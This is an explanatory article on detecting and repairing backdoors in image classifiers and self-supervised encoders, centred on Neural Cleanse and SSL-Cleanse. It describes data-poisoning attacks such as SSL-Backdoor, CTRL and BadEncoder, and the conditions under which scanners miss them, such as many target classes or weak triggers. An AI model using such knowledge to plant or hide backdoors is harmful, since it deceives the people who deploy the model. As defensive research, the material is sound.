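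An attacker can also plant triggers for several target classes. In the ten-class example, suppose five target classes have masks of 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, and the rest have 58, 60, 61, 62 and 65. The median falls to 37 and the median deviation rises to 23.5, so the smallest mask has an index of only 0.7 and none of the target classes is an outlier. In the experiments, detection failed well before half of the classes were targets. Wang and colleagues could detect up to three target classes on MNIST (30% of the classes), 24 on PubFig (36.9%) and 375 on YouTube Face (29.2%). On GTSRB, detection became very difficult with more than eight (18.6%).

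In these models, the search still recovered the correct trigger for every target class, and the masks of those triggers were all smaller than the masks of the other classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered triggers by eye or repair every class without waiting for an alarm. When they repaired every class in a GTSRB model that had a trigger for each of its 43 classes, the triggers' average success rate fell to 2.83%.

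Several triggers for the same target class are a different problem, because each search returns only one trigger. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to the same traffic sign, and one round of detection and repair dealt with only one of them. After three rounds, every trigger worked on less than 5% of images. Reese and colleagues also list multiple triggers for one label among the weaknesses of trigger recovery in the TrojAI programme.

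The search time grows with the number of classes. On YouTube Face, each search took 14.6 seconds, so searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. For more complicated models, a full scan could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues shortened the YouTube Face scan to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early and completing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes, plus 100 random ones to estimate the spread. This changed the index only from 3.91 to 3.92. Scans are still slow on newer hardware because models have grown too. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) needed six hours on an A100 processor to scan 50 classes of a model based on CLIP.

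A search for one change that works on images from every class may miss a source-specific trigger. Wang and colleagues propose searching every pair of source and target class separately, and this worked in a test on MNIST with one such pair. MNIST has only 90 ordered pairs, but YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million, which would take about nine months to search at 14.6 seconds each. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could be much faster but didn't test it.

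### Why a classifier on top of an encoder is not enough

Neural Cleanse can't examine an encoder directly, because its objective needs class probabilities. A defender might get around this by training a downstream classifier on the encoder and scanning the two together for an inherited backdoor.

Zheng and colleagues tried this with encoders trained on CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target class. They used two data-only attacks: SSL-Backdoor, the patch attack of Saha and colleagues, and CTRL, which uses a global trigger. For each attack, they built classifiers for three tasks. Jia and colleagues had already scanned classifiers built on encoders with their own BadEncoder backdoor, and Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, did the same with an encoder whose target was a picture of the house number 1. The other encoders in the table were also trained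 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Classifier built for | Target class in the task? | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, Zheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 2.05 |
| | STL-10 | Yes | 1.42 |
| | GTSRB | No | 1.68 |
| CTRL, Zheng and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.52 |
| | STL-10 | Yes | 1.28 |
| | GTSRB | No | 1.16 |
| BadEncoder, Jia and colleagues | GTSRB | Yes | 1.94 |
| | SVHN house numbers | Yes | 1.34 |
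| | STL-10 | Yes | 1.25 |
| House number 1, Feng and colleagues | SVHN house numbers | Yes | 2.18 |
| | STL-10 | No | 1.23 |
| | GTSRB | No | 1.49 |

Only two of the twelve scans crossed the threshold, and one of them, for SSL-Backdoor, did so by just 0.05. Feng and colleagues conclude that the defender needs to know which task the attacker had in mind. Zheng and colleagues likewise report that detection weakens when the task shares fewer classes with CIFAR-10. Both detections happened on tasks that included the target class, which fits this explanation. But knowing the task wasn't enough in the other six scans where the target class was present. For SSL-Backdoor, the index was even lower on STL-10, which includes aeroplanes, than on traffic signs.

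The strength of the attack may also matter. Zheng and colleagues report that SSL-Backdoor worked on only 38% to 48% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, depending on how they trained the encoder. Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on more than 99% of images, and a trigger as small as the attacker's might not reach that threshold. The search would then have to enlarge the mask, which would make the target class look more like the others.

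That can't explain Feng and colleagues' results, because their attack worked on every triggered house number. They also found that an encoder backdoored on CIFAR-10 gave triggered images almost identical vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Any classifier should put nearly all of those vectors in the same class, even if the attacker's target isn't one of its classes, and Neural Cleanse should then find a shortcut to that class. Perhaps the vectors lay close to the boundary between two classes, or the trigger worked less well on pictures unlike the encoder's training data. Feng and colleagues don't test either possibility.

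Some users don't train a downstream classifier. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its vector with those of several captions, such as "a photo of a truck". These captions give the defender a list of classes, so Feng and colleagues go too far when they say that existing scanners can't be applied here because there is no classifier to scan. Jindal and colleagues scanned CLIP models in much this way, after adapting them to particular tasks with a small extra network. Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.495, but the backdoors in the main test were in the extra network, not the encoder.

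Even if these scans were more reliable, a defender who publishes or downloads a general-purpose encoder can't build a classifier for every task someone might use it for. Feng and colleagues needed 19 to 66 minutes to train and scan each of their three small classifiers, and each also required labelled images. SSL-Cleanse keeps the mask, the size penalty and the anomaly index, but searches for changes that move images towards clusters of similar vectors, which it can find without labels.

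## How SSL-Cleanse recovers a trigger from an encoder without labels

SSL-Cleanse sorts an encoder's vectors into clusters and measures how much images have to change for their vectors to move towards each cluster. If one cluster is much easier to reach than the rest, the encoder may have a backdoor. The method has three steps.

1. It estimates how many clusters the vectors form.
2. For each cluster, it searches for two changes that move other images' vectors towards that cluster. One search favours changes that cover few pixels, and the other favours faint changes.
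3. It flags the encoder if any change is unusually small compared with the others from the same kind of search.

### SSL-Backdoor and CTRL

Zheng and colleagues designed the method for two attacks in which the attacker only poisons data. The first is SSL-Backdoor, whose trigger is a patch that appears only on some training images of the target class. Saha and colleagues, who created the attack, think the encoder learns to detect the patch because it looks nearly the same wherever it appears, and then treats it as a feature of the target class. A picture of a boat with the patch therefore gets a vector close to those of target-class images.

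The strength of this attack varies a lot. With BYOL encoders, the number of triggered images wrongly assigned to the target class ranged from 289 out of 5,000 when the target was "vacuum cleaner" to 3,682 when it was "gas mask". With MoCo v2, a contrastive method, the average over ten pairs of trigger and target was 461, about a third of the average for BYOL.

The second attack is CTRL, by Li and colleagues. Its trigger is a faint repeating pattern over the whole image, made by changing the image's spatial frequencies. Cropping can remove a patch but leaves much of this pattern. Li and colleagues compared the two attacks with 1% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the range of success rates across three training methods.

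| Dataset | SSL-Backdoor | CTRL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.2–53.1% | 61.9–85.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2–6.3% | 42.3–83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 5.5–10.2% | 20.4–39.2% |

Their figure for SSL-Backdoor with BYOL on ImageNet-100 is 7.6%, but Saha and colleagues reached about 29% with half as much poison. Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, which may have weakened the patch. Whatever the cause, many of these backdoors are much weaker than those in the Neural Cleanse experiments, so their triggers should be harder to recover.

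Both attacks move images towards a region of similar vectors, which need not belong to a single class. When Saha and colleagues attacked an encoder trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with "Rottweiler" as the target, the five classes that received the most triggered images were all dog breeds. When Li and colleagues used a downstream task that did not include their target class, "truck", the classifier tended to put triggered images in related classes such as "bus", "pickup truck" and "train". A cluster of similar vectors is therefore a reasonable substitute for a class when the defender has no labels.

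Saha and colleagues illustrated this with a two-dimensional plot of a backdoored encoder's vectors, in which 50 triggered images lay near the target class. With a clean encoder, the same images were spread almost evenly. Reducing long vectors to two dimensions distorts distances, so the plot is only suggestive. Li and colleagues measured this more directly. For each of 1,000 triggered images, they found the 100 clean images with the nearest vectors and counted how many belonged to the target class. At some trigger strengths, nearly all did.

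This overlap causes problems for defences that expect triggered images to form a separate group. SCAn, one such defence, caught 97% of triggered images when an ordinary classifier had a backdoor with a patch trigger, while flagging 0.5% of clean images. It caught only 28% with CTRL. The type of trigger accounts for part of the difference, because SCAn caught 63% in an ordinary classifier with the same kind of frequency trigger as CTRL.

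Li and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse against CTRL. It failed in every trial, with an average anomaly index of only 0.72.

### What the defender needs

Besides the encoder's weights, SSL-Cleanse needs a small set of unlabelled images. It uses these instead of Neural Cleanse's list of classes to decide where to search, so they have to be varied enough. If the defender's set contains no dogs, none of its clusters will correspond to dogs, and a search towards the other clusters may miss a backdoor whose target is "Rottweiler". Pictures of other breeds might be enough, since triggered images also landed in those breeds' classes. Zheng and colleagues also found that detection improved when the defender had a larger share of the data. ImageNet-100 has about 1,300 training images per class, so a random 1% of it would contain about 13 of each.

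### Estimating the number of clusters

SSL-Cleanse forms the clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that sorts vectors into K groups. K-means starts with K provisional centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The algorithm returns K groups for any K, even if the data don't naturally form that many, so the defender needs another way to choose K.

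Zheng and colleagues use the silhouette score, which measures how well each vector fits its cluster. Let a be the vector's average distance to the other vectors in its own cluster. Let b be its average distance to the vectors in another cluster, taking whichever cluster gives the smallest value. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and lies between −1 and 1. It is near 1 if the vector is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and negative if another cluster is closer. Averaging over all vectors gives one score for each K.

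Suppose five vectors have one coordinate each: 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9. With K = 2, K-means puts 0, 1 and 2 in one cluster and 8 and 9 in the other. For the vector at 2, a is its average distance to 0 and 1, which is 1.5, and b is its average distance to 8 and 9, which is 6.5. Its score is (6.5 − 1.5) / 6.5, or 0.77, and the average score over all five vectors is 0.84. With K = 3, K-means has to split a group, for instance by putting 2 in its own cluster. A cluster of one scores 0 by convention, and the vector at 1 also scores 0 because it is equally far from 0 and 2. The average drops to 0.44, so two clusters fit better.

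The best K is rarely this clear for real image vectors. They have hundreds of coordinates, and distances tend to become similar in so many dimensions, which makes high silhouette scores hard to reach. SSL-Cleanse therefore plots the score against K and looks for an elbow, a point after which the curve stops rising quickly, rather than just taking the highest score.

SSL-Cleanse finds the elbow with a rule called Kneedle, which rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts the rescaled K from the rescaled score. The difference is large where the curve has gained most of its height at a small K. Kneedle counts a peak in the difference as an elbow if a large enough drop follows it, and SSL-Cleanse takes the first elbow.

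An early bump in the curve can produce a false elbow. On ImageNet-100, Zheng and colleagues found the first elbow at K = 20, although the dataset has 100 classes. They then smoothed the curve by averaging the scores over a sliding window of neighbouring values of K, which moved the first elbow to K = 100.

When the window extends past either end of the range, SSL-Cleanse uses zeros for the missing scores. The next table shows the effect on five invented scores with a window of three.

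| K | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Average, with zeros beyond the ends | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Average of the available scores only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

At its usual sensitivity, Kneedle picks 20 from the raw scores because of the bump. With the padded averages it picks 40, but only because the zero lowers the last average from 0.73 to 0.48. Without the padding, the averaged curve keeps rising and Kneedle finds no elbow.

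The padding zeros affect only values of K within half a window of either end. Zheng and colleagues' plot for ImageNet-100 runs from 10 to 150, so the padding probably didn't create the elbow at 100 unless the window was wide. But if the data had 100 natural groups and a defender stopped the search at 60, the drop from padding could produce a misleading elbow just below 60.

The agreement with the number of classes is encouraging, but the researchers already knew how many classes that dataset had. A set of photographs from the web has no established number of classes to compare with. One person might group all dogs together and another might separate the breeds, and the silhouette curve could have an elbow at either level.

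Li and colleagues tested activation clustering, an earlier defence that also uses the silhouette score, against CTRL. It splits each class's training images into groups and treats a high score as a sign that poisoned images form their own group. Even though the defence had labels, the target class scored lower than some clean classes. SSL-Cleanse avoids this problem because it uses the score only to choose K and doesn't need the defender's data to contain poisoned images.

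### Two searches for each cluster

Once it has the clusters, SSL-Cleanse takes each in turn as a possible target. Like Neural Cleanse, it searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ, and uses them to turn an image x from outside the target cluster into a changed image x′. Let c be an image from inside the cluster, and let f(x′) and f(c) be the vectors that the encoder gives to the two images. The first search looks for a patch trigger by minimising

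ℓ(f(x′), f(c)) + λ · |m|

and the second looks for a global trigger by minimising

ℓ(f(x′), f(c)) + λ · ‖m · Δ‖

The term ℓ is small when the two vectors are similar. The penalty weight λ and the mask size |m| mean the same as in Neural Cleanse, though λ may have a different value. The product m · Δ is the pattern multiplied by the mask, and its magnitude ‖m · Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The search keeps the encoder fixed and adjusts only m and Δ, over many pairs of x and c.

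Zheng and colleagues label ℓ as MSE, short for mean squared error, but they calculate it from cosine similarity. The two are closely related. If a and b are vectors of length 1, then

squared distance between a and b = 2 − 2 × cosine similarity

so a similarity of 0.2 corresponds to a squared distance of 1.6, and a similarity of 0.95 to one of 0.1. For such vectors, minimising the distance and maximising the similarity give the same result. For vectors of other lengths they differ, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Contrastive training also compares directions, which makes cosine similarity the better choice here.

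The two penalties matter because they can rank a patch and a faint global pattern in opposite orders. The table compares an opaque patch with changes that cover the whole image, using a single-channel image of 32 by 32 pixels and a pattern with the value 1 everywhere.

| Trigger | Mask size | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels at full strength | 16 | 4.0 |
| All 1,024 pixels at a strength of 0.1 | 102 | 3.2 |
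| All 1,024 pixels at a strength of 0.03 | 31 | 0.96 |

The pattern at a strength of 0.1 has a mask size more than six times that of the patch, but a smaller magnitude, because squaring shrinks small values much more than large ones. Penalising mask size therefore tends to concentrate the change in a few pixels, while penalising magnitude tends to spread it out. This is probably part of why Neural Cleanse, which penalises only mask size, did so badly against CTRL.

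As with Neural Cleanse, the recovered change may not look like the attacker's trigger. A fixed blend also can't reproduce every trigger exactly. For example, a trigger that adds a small amount to some pixels and subtracts it from others leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, but blending in a pattern also slightly reduces the picture's contrast.

Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger that makes the model put 99% of images in the target class. An encoder has no class boundaries, so the search has no equivalent goal. If a change raises an image's similarity to a cluster from 0.1 to 0.6, one downstream classifier might put the image in the target class and another might not. The size of the recovered trigger therefore depends partly on how similar the search requires the vectors to be.

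The search also depends on how tight the target cluster is, because it compares x′ with many images from that cluster, and a single vector can't match them all if they point in different directions. Suppose K-means has merged five equally common classes, each with nearly identical vectors, and the classes lie at right angles to one another. A perfect backdoor into one of these classes gives a similarity of 1 to that class and 0 to the other four, so the average is only 0.2. The highest possible average is 0.45, which requires a vector equally similar to all five classes, and the attacker's trigger doesn't produce one.

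This is why estimating 20 clusters instead of 100 on ImageNet-100 could do harm. Each cluster would contain about five classes on average. K-means tends to merge classes that are already similar, so the damage would usually be less than in the example. If each pair of the five classes had a similarity of 0.6, the same backdoor would give an average of 0.68 out of a possible 0.82. But the search could still raise that average by enlarging the trigger and pulling the vector away from the true target.

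Choosing too many clusters is probably less harmful to the search. If the target class is split into several clusters, the attacker's shortcut leads close to all of them, and each should yield a small trigger. The search would take longer, though, because SSL-Cleanse runs two searches per cluster, or 20 for ten clusters and 200 for 100. Zheng and colleagues criticise Neural Cleanse because its computation grows with the square of the number of classes. That is true when the defender searches every pair of source and target class, but the standard version needs only one search per class, so SSL-Cleanse scales no better.

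Both searches target regions where the encoder already places the defender's images. Chen and colleagues note in *DEFUSE* that a backdoored encoder may instead give triggered images vectors that don't correspond to any meaningful picture. A search directed at clusters of ordinary images might miss such a backdoor.

### Flagging an unusually small trigger

The searches produce one list of the patch triggers' mask sizes and another of the global triggers' magnitudes, each with one number per cluster. SSL-Cleanse calculates the anomaly index separately for each list, as Neural Cleanse does for classes. It flags the encoder if any trigger in either list is smaller than that list's median and has an index above 2.

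Suppose an encoder has ten clusters and a backdoor with a faint global trigger. The mask sizes are 88, 90, 91, 93, 94, 96, 97, 99, 102 and 105, with the target cluster at 93, so nothing stands out. The magnitudes are 5.8, 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3, 6.4, 6.5, 6.6, 6.8 and, for the target cluster, 2.9. Their median is 6.25 and the median deviation is 0.25. The index of the target cluster is therefore

3.35 / (1.4826 × 0.25) ≈ 9.0

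and SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder on the strength of the second list alone. The clusters also have no names, so the defender learns which group of images is easy to reach and has to look at the pictures to guess the target class.

The threshold of 2 is the same for any number of clusters, so false alarms become more likely as the number of clusters grows, just as they do with more classes in Neural Cleanse. If the sizes for a clean encoder were independent and normally distributed, the probability of at least one false alarm among K clusters would be

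1 − (1 − 0.0228)ᴷ

where 0.0228 is the chance that a single trigger falls below the cut. The table also shows the result for two lists, if they were independent of each other, and the threshold that would bring the combined rate down to 5%.

| Clusters | False alarm in one list | False alarm in either of two lists | Threshold for 5% over both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 37% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 37% | 60% | 3.0 |
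| 100 | 90% | 99% | 3.5 |

These figures only illustrate how the rule depends on the number of clusters. Zheng and colleagues measured far lower false alarm rates, so real trigger sizes can't behave like independent draws from a normal distribution.

One likely reason is that mask sizes can't be negative. Suppose the median mask size is 60 and the scaled median deviation, the denominator of the anomaly index, is 30. Even a trigger of size 0 would have an index of only 60 / 30 = 2, so the test could never flag a small trigger. With a deviation of 20, it would flag only triggers smaller than 20. When clusters vary a lot in how hard they are to reach, the test is therefore less likely to flag a clean encoder by mistake, but also more likely to miss a real backdoor.

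The sizes are also not independent, because all the searches use the same encoder and draw on the same small set of images, and neighbouring clusters may be easy or hard to reach for the same reasons. The two lists probably overlap too, since a cluster that images can reach with a small patch may often be reachable with a faint pattern.

The number of clusters also affects how stable the test is. With ten clusters, the median deviation depends on only a few values, and a small change in one of them can move the index across the threshold. With 100 clusters, the median deviation is much steadier, and a target class that occupies several clusters hardly shifts the median. If a target class occupies ten of the 100 clusters, the other 90 still determine what size counts as normal. If it occupies five of ten, the test can miss the backdoor, as in the earlier example with five target classes.

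A defender could raise the threshold as the number of clusters grows, but the values in the table assume a normal distribution and might be stricter than necessary. A defender with enough clean encoders of the same kind would do better to set the threshold by running the test on them.

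## How accurate SSL-Cleanse is, and how it repairs an encoder

Zheng and colleagues ran SSL-Cleanse on 600 backdoored and 600 clean encoders, all ResNet-18 networks, a standard 18-layer design. The encoders covered 12 combinations of two datasets (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100), two attacks (SSL-Backdoor and CTRL) and three training methods, with 50 backdoored and 50 clean encoders for each combination.

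SSL-Cleanse flagged 450 of the backdoored encoders (75%) and 74 of the clean ones (12.3%), so it classified 976 of the 1,200 correctly (81.33%). It did clearly better than building a classifier on top of the encoder and scanning it with Neural Cleanse, which crossed the threshold in only two of the 12 scans described earlier.

The abstract gives an average "detection success rate" of 82.2% on ImageNet-100. This must be the accuracy over backdoored and clean encoders together, because 493 out of 600 comes to 82.2%, and no whole number out of the 300 backdoored encoders does. The remaining 483 correct answers were on CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 80.5%. SSL-Cleanse therefore did about as well with 100 classes as with ten, even though it had many more clusters to search and many more chances to raise a false alarm.

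In Zheng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the CTRL attack worked on 60% to 82% of triggered images. *DIFT*, a paper by Zhu, Jin and colleagues on removing poisoned images during training, reports 97.8% to 99.0% for the same attack and dataset. A more reliable backdoor gives the search a better shortcut to find, but if the extra reliability comes from a more intense pattern, the recovered trigger will also be larger, so detection could become easier or harder.

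### A discrepancy in the results

Zheng and colleagues also varied the share of the data that the defender has, and accuracy rose as the share grew. With 10% of CIFAR-10, they report that SSL-Cleanse caught 38 of 50 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 8 of 50 clean ones. In their main results, they report 36 and 4 for what should be the same test.

The two versions have similar accuracies, 80% and 82%, but one has twice the false alarm rate of the other. The numbers 38 and 8 exactly match the main results for ImageNet-100 with BYOL and SSL-Backdoor, so someone may have copied figures from the wrong dataset into the row. They could also come from a second run, since counts out of 50 easily vary by three or four.

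### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Half of the encoders in the experiment had backdoors. Nobody knows what share of the encoders people download have them, but it is presumably much lower. Suppose it is 1 in 100, and SSL-Cleanse performs as it did on ImageNet-100 with BYOL and SSL-Backdoor, where it detected 76% of backdoored encoders and flagged 16% of clean ones.

If 100 out of 10,000 encoders have a backdoor, the test flags 76 of them. It also flags 1,584 of the 9,900 clean encoders, so only about 4.6% of the 1,660 flagged encoders have a backdoor.

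In general, if p is the share of encoders with a backdoor, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, then

share of flagged encoders with a backdoor = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · a)

The next table applies this formula, and the matching one for encoders that pass, to other values of p.

| Encoders with a backdoor | Share of flagged encoders with a backdoor | Share of passed encoders with a backdoor |
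|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 22% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when backdoors are rare. If 1 in 100 encoders had a backdoor, SSL-Cleanse would classify about 84% of encoders correctly, while a test that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly even though it would find no backdoors.

The 4.6% figure is uncertain because it is based on 50 encoders of each kind. With sampling error alone, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%, and the false alarm rate from about 8% to 29%. The share of flagged encoders with a backdoor could then be between 2% and 9%. The CIFAR-10 counts of 36 detections and 4 false alarms would instead give 8.3%.

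A defender who rejected every flagged encoder would mostly reject clean ones. A flag is more useful as a reason to investigate further, for example by examining the recovered trigger and the images in the suspicious cluster. A second detector would also help. If it had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, about 19% of the encoders that both detectors flagged would have a backdoor. Running SSL-Cleanse twice wouldn't achieve this, because a cluster of a clean encoder that was unusually easy to reach the first time would probably still be easy to reach the second time.

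### Training the encoder to ignore the trigger

A defender can also try to repair a flagged encoder. Training a new one from scratch would avoid the backdoor, but it needs a large, clean dataset and much more computing time. Zheng and colleagues propose a repair that needs only the small set of unlabelled images and the recovered trigger.

1. The defender makes a copy of the encoder and freezes the original, so that only the copy can change.
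2. For each image, the defender makes two random variants by cropping, recolouring and similar operations, as in contrastive training.
3. Half of the time, the defender adds the recovered trigger to the second variant.
4. The original encoder turns the first variant into a vector, and the copy does the same with the second. Training adjusts the copy to make the two vectors more similar.

If f is the original, f′ the copy, x₁ the first variant and x₂ the second, training maximises

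similarity of f(x₁) and f′(x̂₂)

where x̂₂ is x₂ with the trigger half of the time and x₂ unchanged otherwise.

For example, if the backdoor's target is "airplane" and the picture shows a ship, the original encoder gives the clean variant a vector among the ships. The copy starts out identical to the original, so it gives the triggered variant a vector among the aeroplanes, and the similarity between the two vectors might be 0.1. Training pushes this similarity towards 1. It does the same for the dogs, lorries and other pictures in the defender's set, moving each triggered variant's vector towards that of its clean variant. The copy can match all of these vectors only by ignoring the trigger.

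The original encoder still contains the backdoor, but it can serve as a reference because the defender shows it only clean images, which don't activate the backdoor. Freezing it prevents the two networks from both changing to give every image the same vector, which would make their outputs match perfectly but leave them useless for classification.

### Why half of the images have no trigger

Training on images with the trigger teaches the copy to ignore it, and training on images without the trigger keeps the copy's other representations from changing. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested two similar objectives separately in *SSLDefender*. One brings an encoder's outputs for triggered images closer to its outputs for clean ones. The other keeps its outputs for clean images close to those of a reference encoder. The table shows their results for an encoder that was trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10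 and has the BadEncoder backdoor.

| Objective | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.98% | 98.92% |
| Ignore the trigger | 73.54% | 0.94% |
| Preserve clean representations | 79.11% | 65.27% |
| Both | 81.16% | 0.58% |

Training the encoder only to ignore the trigger removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by more than seven points. When training only preserved clean representations, the encoder kept most of its accuracy, but most of the backdoor remained.

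*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* reports a similar result. The researchers trained a new network, starting from random weights, to reproduce a backdoored encoder's vectors on clean images only, and the attack still worked on 69.04% of triggered images. Imitating an encoder on clean images can therefore transfer its backdoor. SSL-Cleanse starts from a copy that already has the backdoor, so it depends even more on the images with the trigger to remove it.

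The exact SSLDefender figures deserve less trust than their two decimal places suggest. Zhang and colleagues say they ran each test five times, and they give the 0.58% in the table a standard deviation of 2.09. But five non-negative percentages that average 0.58 can have a standard deviation of at most 1.30. Several other entries have the same problem. The averages may still be right, and the pattern in the table is what one would expect.

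### How well the repair worked

Before the repair, the attacks in Zheng and colleagues' experiments worked on between 32% and 82% of triggered images. Afterwards, they worked on less than 2% in every case and 0.3% on average. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one to two percentage points.

An average of 0.3% is about as low as this measure can go, because even a classifier with no backdoor puts some images in the target class by mistake. If such a classifier labels 90% of images correctly across ten classes and spreads its errors evenly, it puts 1.1% of the images from each other class in the target class. With 100 classes and an accuracy of 60%, the figure is 0.4%. The attack's remaining successes against the repaired encoders may therefore be ordinary errors.

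The repair worked for patch and global triggers, and with all three training methods. The experiments didn't include the stronger backdoors that attackers can plant when they control training, such as the one in the table above.

The time SSL-Cleanse saves over retraining depends on the number of clusters. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues needed 63 seconds to recover a trigger and 112 seconds to unlearn it, compared with 1,601 seconds to retrain the encoder for 100 passes through the data. Their method recovers one trigger for the whole encoder, while SSL-Cleanse runs two searches for each cluster. If each search took 63 seconds, the 20 searches for ten clusters would take 1,260 seconds, and most of the saving would disappear. But retraining often takes many more than 100 passes, and the defender may not have the data for it.

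### Backdoors that the scan misses

The low success rates after repair apply only to encoders that the defender repairs. SSL-Cleanse missed 150 of the 600 backdoored encoders. A defender who repairs only flagged encoders would deploy those 150 with their backdoors intact.

Suppose a defender scans 100 backdoored encoders whose triggers each work on 60% of images. The scan detects 75, and repair reduces their triggers' success rate to 0.3%. The other 25 stay at 60%, so the average over all 100 is 15.2%, about 50 times the rate for the repaired encoders alone. If weak backdoors are harder to detect, the missed encoders would have lower success rates than the rest, and the average would be somewhat lower.

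The defender could instead repair every encoder, flagged or not, much as Wang and colleagues repaired all 43 classes of a traffic-sign classifier. But without a flag, the defender has two candidate triggers for each cluster and no reason to prefer any of them, so an encoder with 100 clusters would have to unlearn 200 triggers. Most would be large changes towards clusters with no backdoor, and some might look like the real contents of those clusters, as when Neural Cleanse recovered a picture of an aeroplane for the class "airplane". Teaching an encoder to ignore such features could damage what it has learned about real aeroplanes.

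The repair does make false alarms less harmful. In the example with 10,000 encoders, the defender could repair the 1,584 clean encoders that the test flagged by mistake rather than reject them. If the repair lowers their accuracy as much as it does for backdoored encoders, each would lose one or two points.

### Repairing with the wrong trigger

The recovered trigger also has to have an effect similar enough to that of the attacker's trigger. Otherwise, the copy learns to ignore a change that the attacker never uses. Meanwhile, the images without a trigger keep the rest of the encoder as it was, which can include the backdoor. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they repaired a face-recognition model by removing neurons.

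Two papers have measured how similar encoder repairs perform with poorly chosen triggers. Both used DECREE, Feng and colleagues' scanner for encoders, which searches for a small change that gives many images nearly identical vectors. Zhang and colleagues also tried three arbitrary triggers that they hadn't recovered from the encoder. The rows from *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* are averages over six pairs of training dataset and downstream task.

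| Source | Attack | Trigger used in the repair | Success before | Success after | Change in clean accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* | BadEncoder | None, only more training on clean images | 97.67% | 17.54% | −8.1 |
| | BadEncoder | DECREE's | 97.67% | 78.10% | −7.6 |
| | SSL-Backdoor | None, only more training on clean images | 50.68% | 16.94% | −2.6 |
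| | SSL-Backdoor | DECREE's | 50.68% | 14.71% | −7.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | BadEncoder | Three arbitrary ones | 98.99% | 41.44–77.44% | +0.6 to +1.1 |
| | BadEncoder | DECREE's | 96.75% | 35.23% | −2.9 |
| | BadEncoder | The one their own method recovered | 98.99% | 1.89% | +0.9 |

Against BadEncoder, repairing the encoder with DECREE's trigger left far more of the backdoor in place than further training on clean images did. In one of the six cases, which paired an encoder trained on STL-10 with a traffic-sign classifier, the attack's success rate rose from 91.24% to 98.44%. The wrong trigger did much less harm against SSL-Backdoor, the attack SSL-Cleanse was built for. The average attack success rate of 14.71% may be close to the minimum for these tasks, since the paper reports that classifiers with no backdoor put a comparable share of triggered images in the target class.

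However, the BadEncoder result may exaggerate the danger. The paper says the repair with DECREE's trigger worked by "reducing the similarity" between clean and triggered images, whereas SSL-Cleanse increases it. The quoted phrase may be a slip, but if the researchers did train the encoder that way, a poor result would be expected.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with DECREE also has a flaw. They report that their repair raised clean accuracy by 6.46 points, from 67.04% to 73.50%. The first number matches an encoder trained with SimCLR in their main results, and the second matches one trained with BYOL, so the gain comes from comparing two different encoders. In the main results, repairing the SimCLR encoder raised accuracy by only 0.35 points. That repair still cut the attack's success rate to 1.95%, so the advantage over DECREE's trigger doesn't depend on the mistake.

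The arbitrary triggers reduced the attack's success rate by 22 to 58 percentage points, although they had no connection with the attacker's trigger. Learning to ignore one change apparently makes an encoder somewhat less sensitive to others. But even in the best case, the attack still worked on two in five triggered images.

A repair can succeed even if the recovered trigger doesn't look like the attacker's. Zhang and colleagues reduced the success rate of a spectral trigger, which changes an image's frequencies, from 89.79% to 0.62% on CIFAR-10 without trying to reproduce the pattern exactly. The triggers that SSL-Cleanse recovered from encoders backdoored with SSL-Backdoor and CTRL must also have been similar enough in effect to the attackers', or the attacks would have kept working.

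The choice of clean images also affects the repair. When Zhang and colleagues used STL-10 images to repair encoders trained on CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor still worked on 15.24% of triggered images, compared with 2.09% when they used CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy was 79.58% instead of 87.42%. A defender who doesn't know what data an encoder was trained on should probably expect similar losses, although SSL-Cleanse's repair may be more or less sensitive to the choice of images.

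A defender can't directly check whether the repair worked, because that would require the attacker's trigger. Scanning the encoder again is a better check than testing it with the recovered trigger, since the scan might find another small trigger if a backdoor remains. But the second scan can miss a backdoor for the same reasons as the first.

### Tests by other researchers

There is little independent evidence on SSL-Cleanse. *GhostEncoder* (2023), which describes an attack with invisible triggers that vary from image to image, reports that the repair reduced clean accuracy to 24.05%. Before any defence, classifiers built on the paper's backdoored encoders scored between 50.62% and 84.97%. The paper concludes that SSL-Cleanse can't directly handle global triggers like its own.

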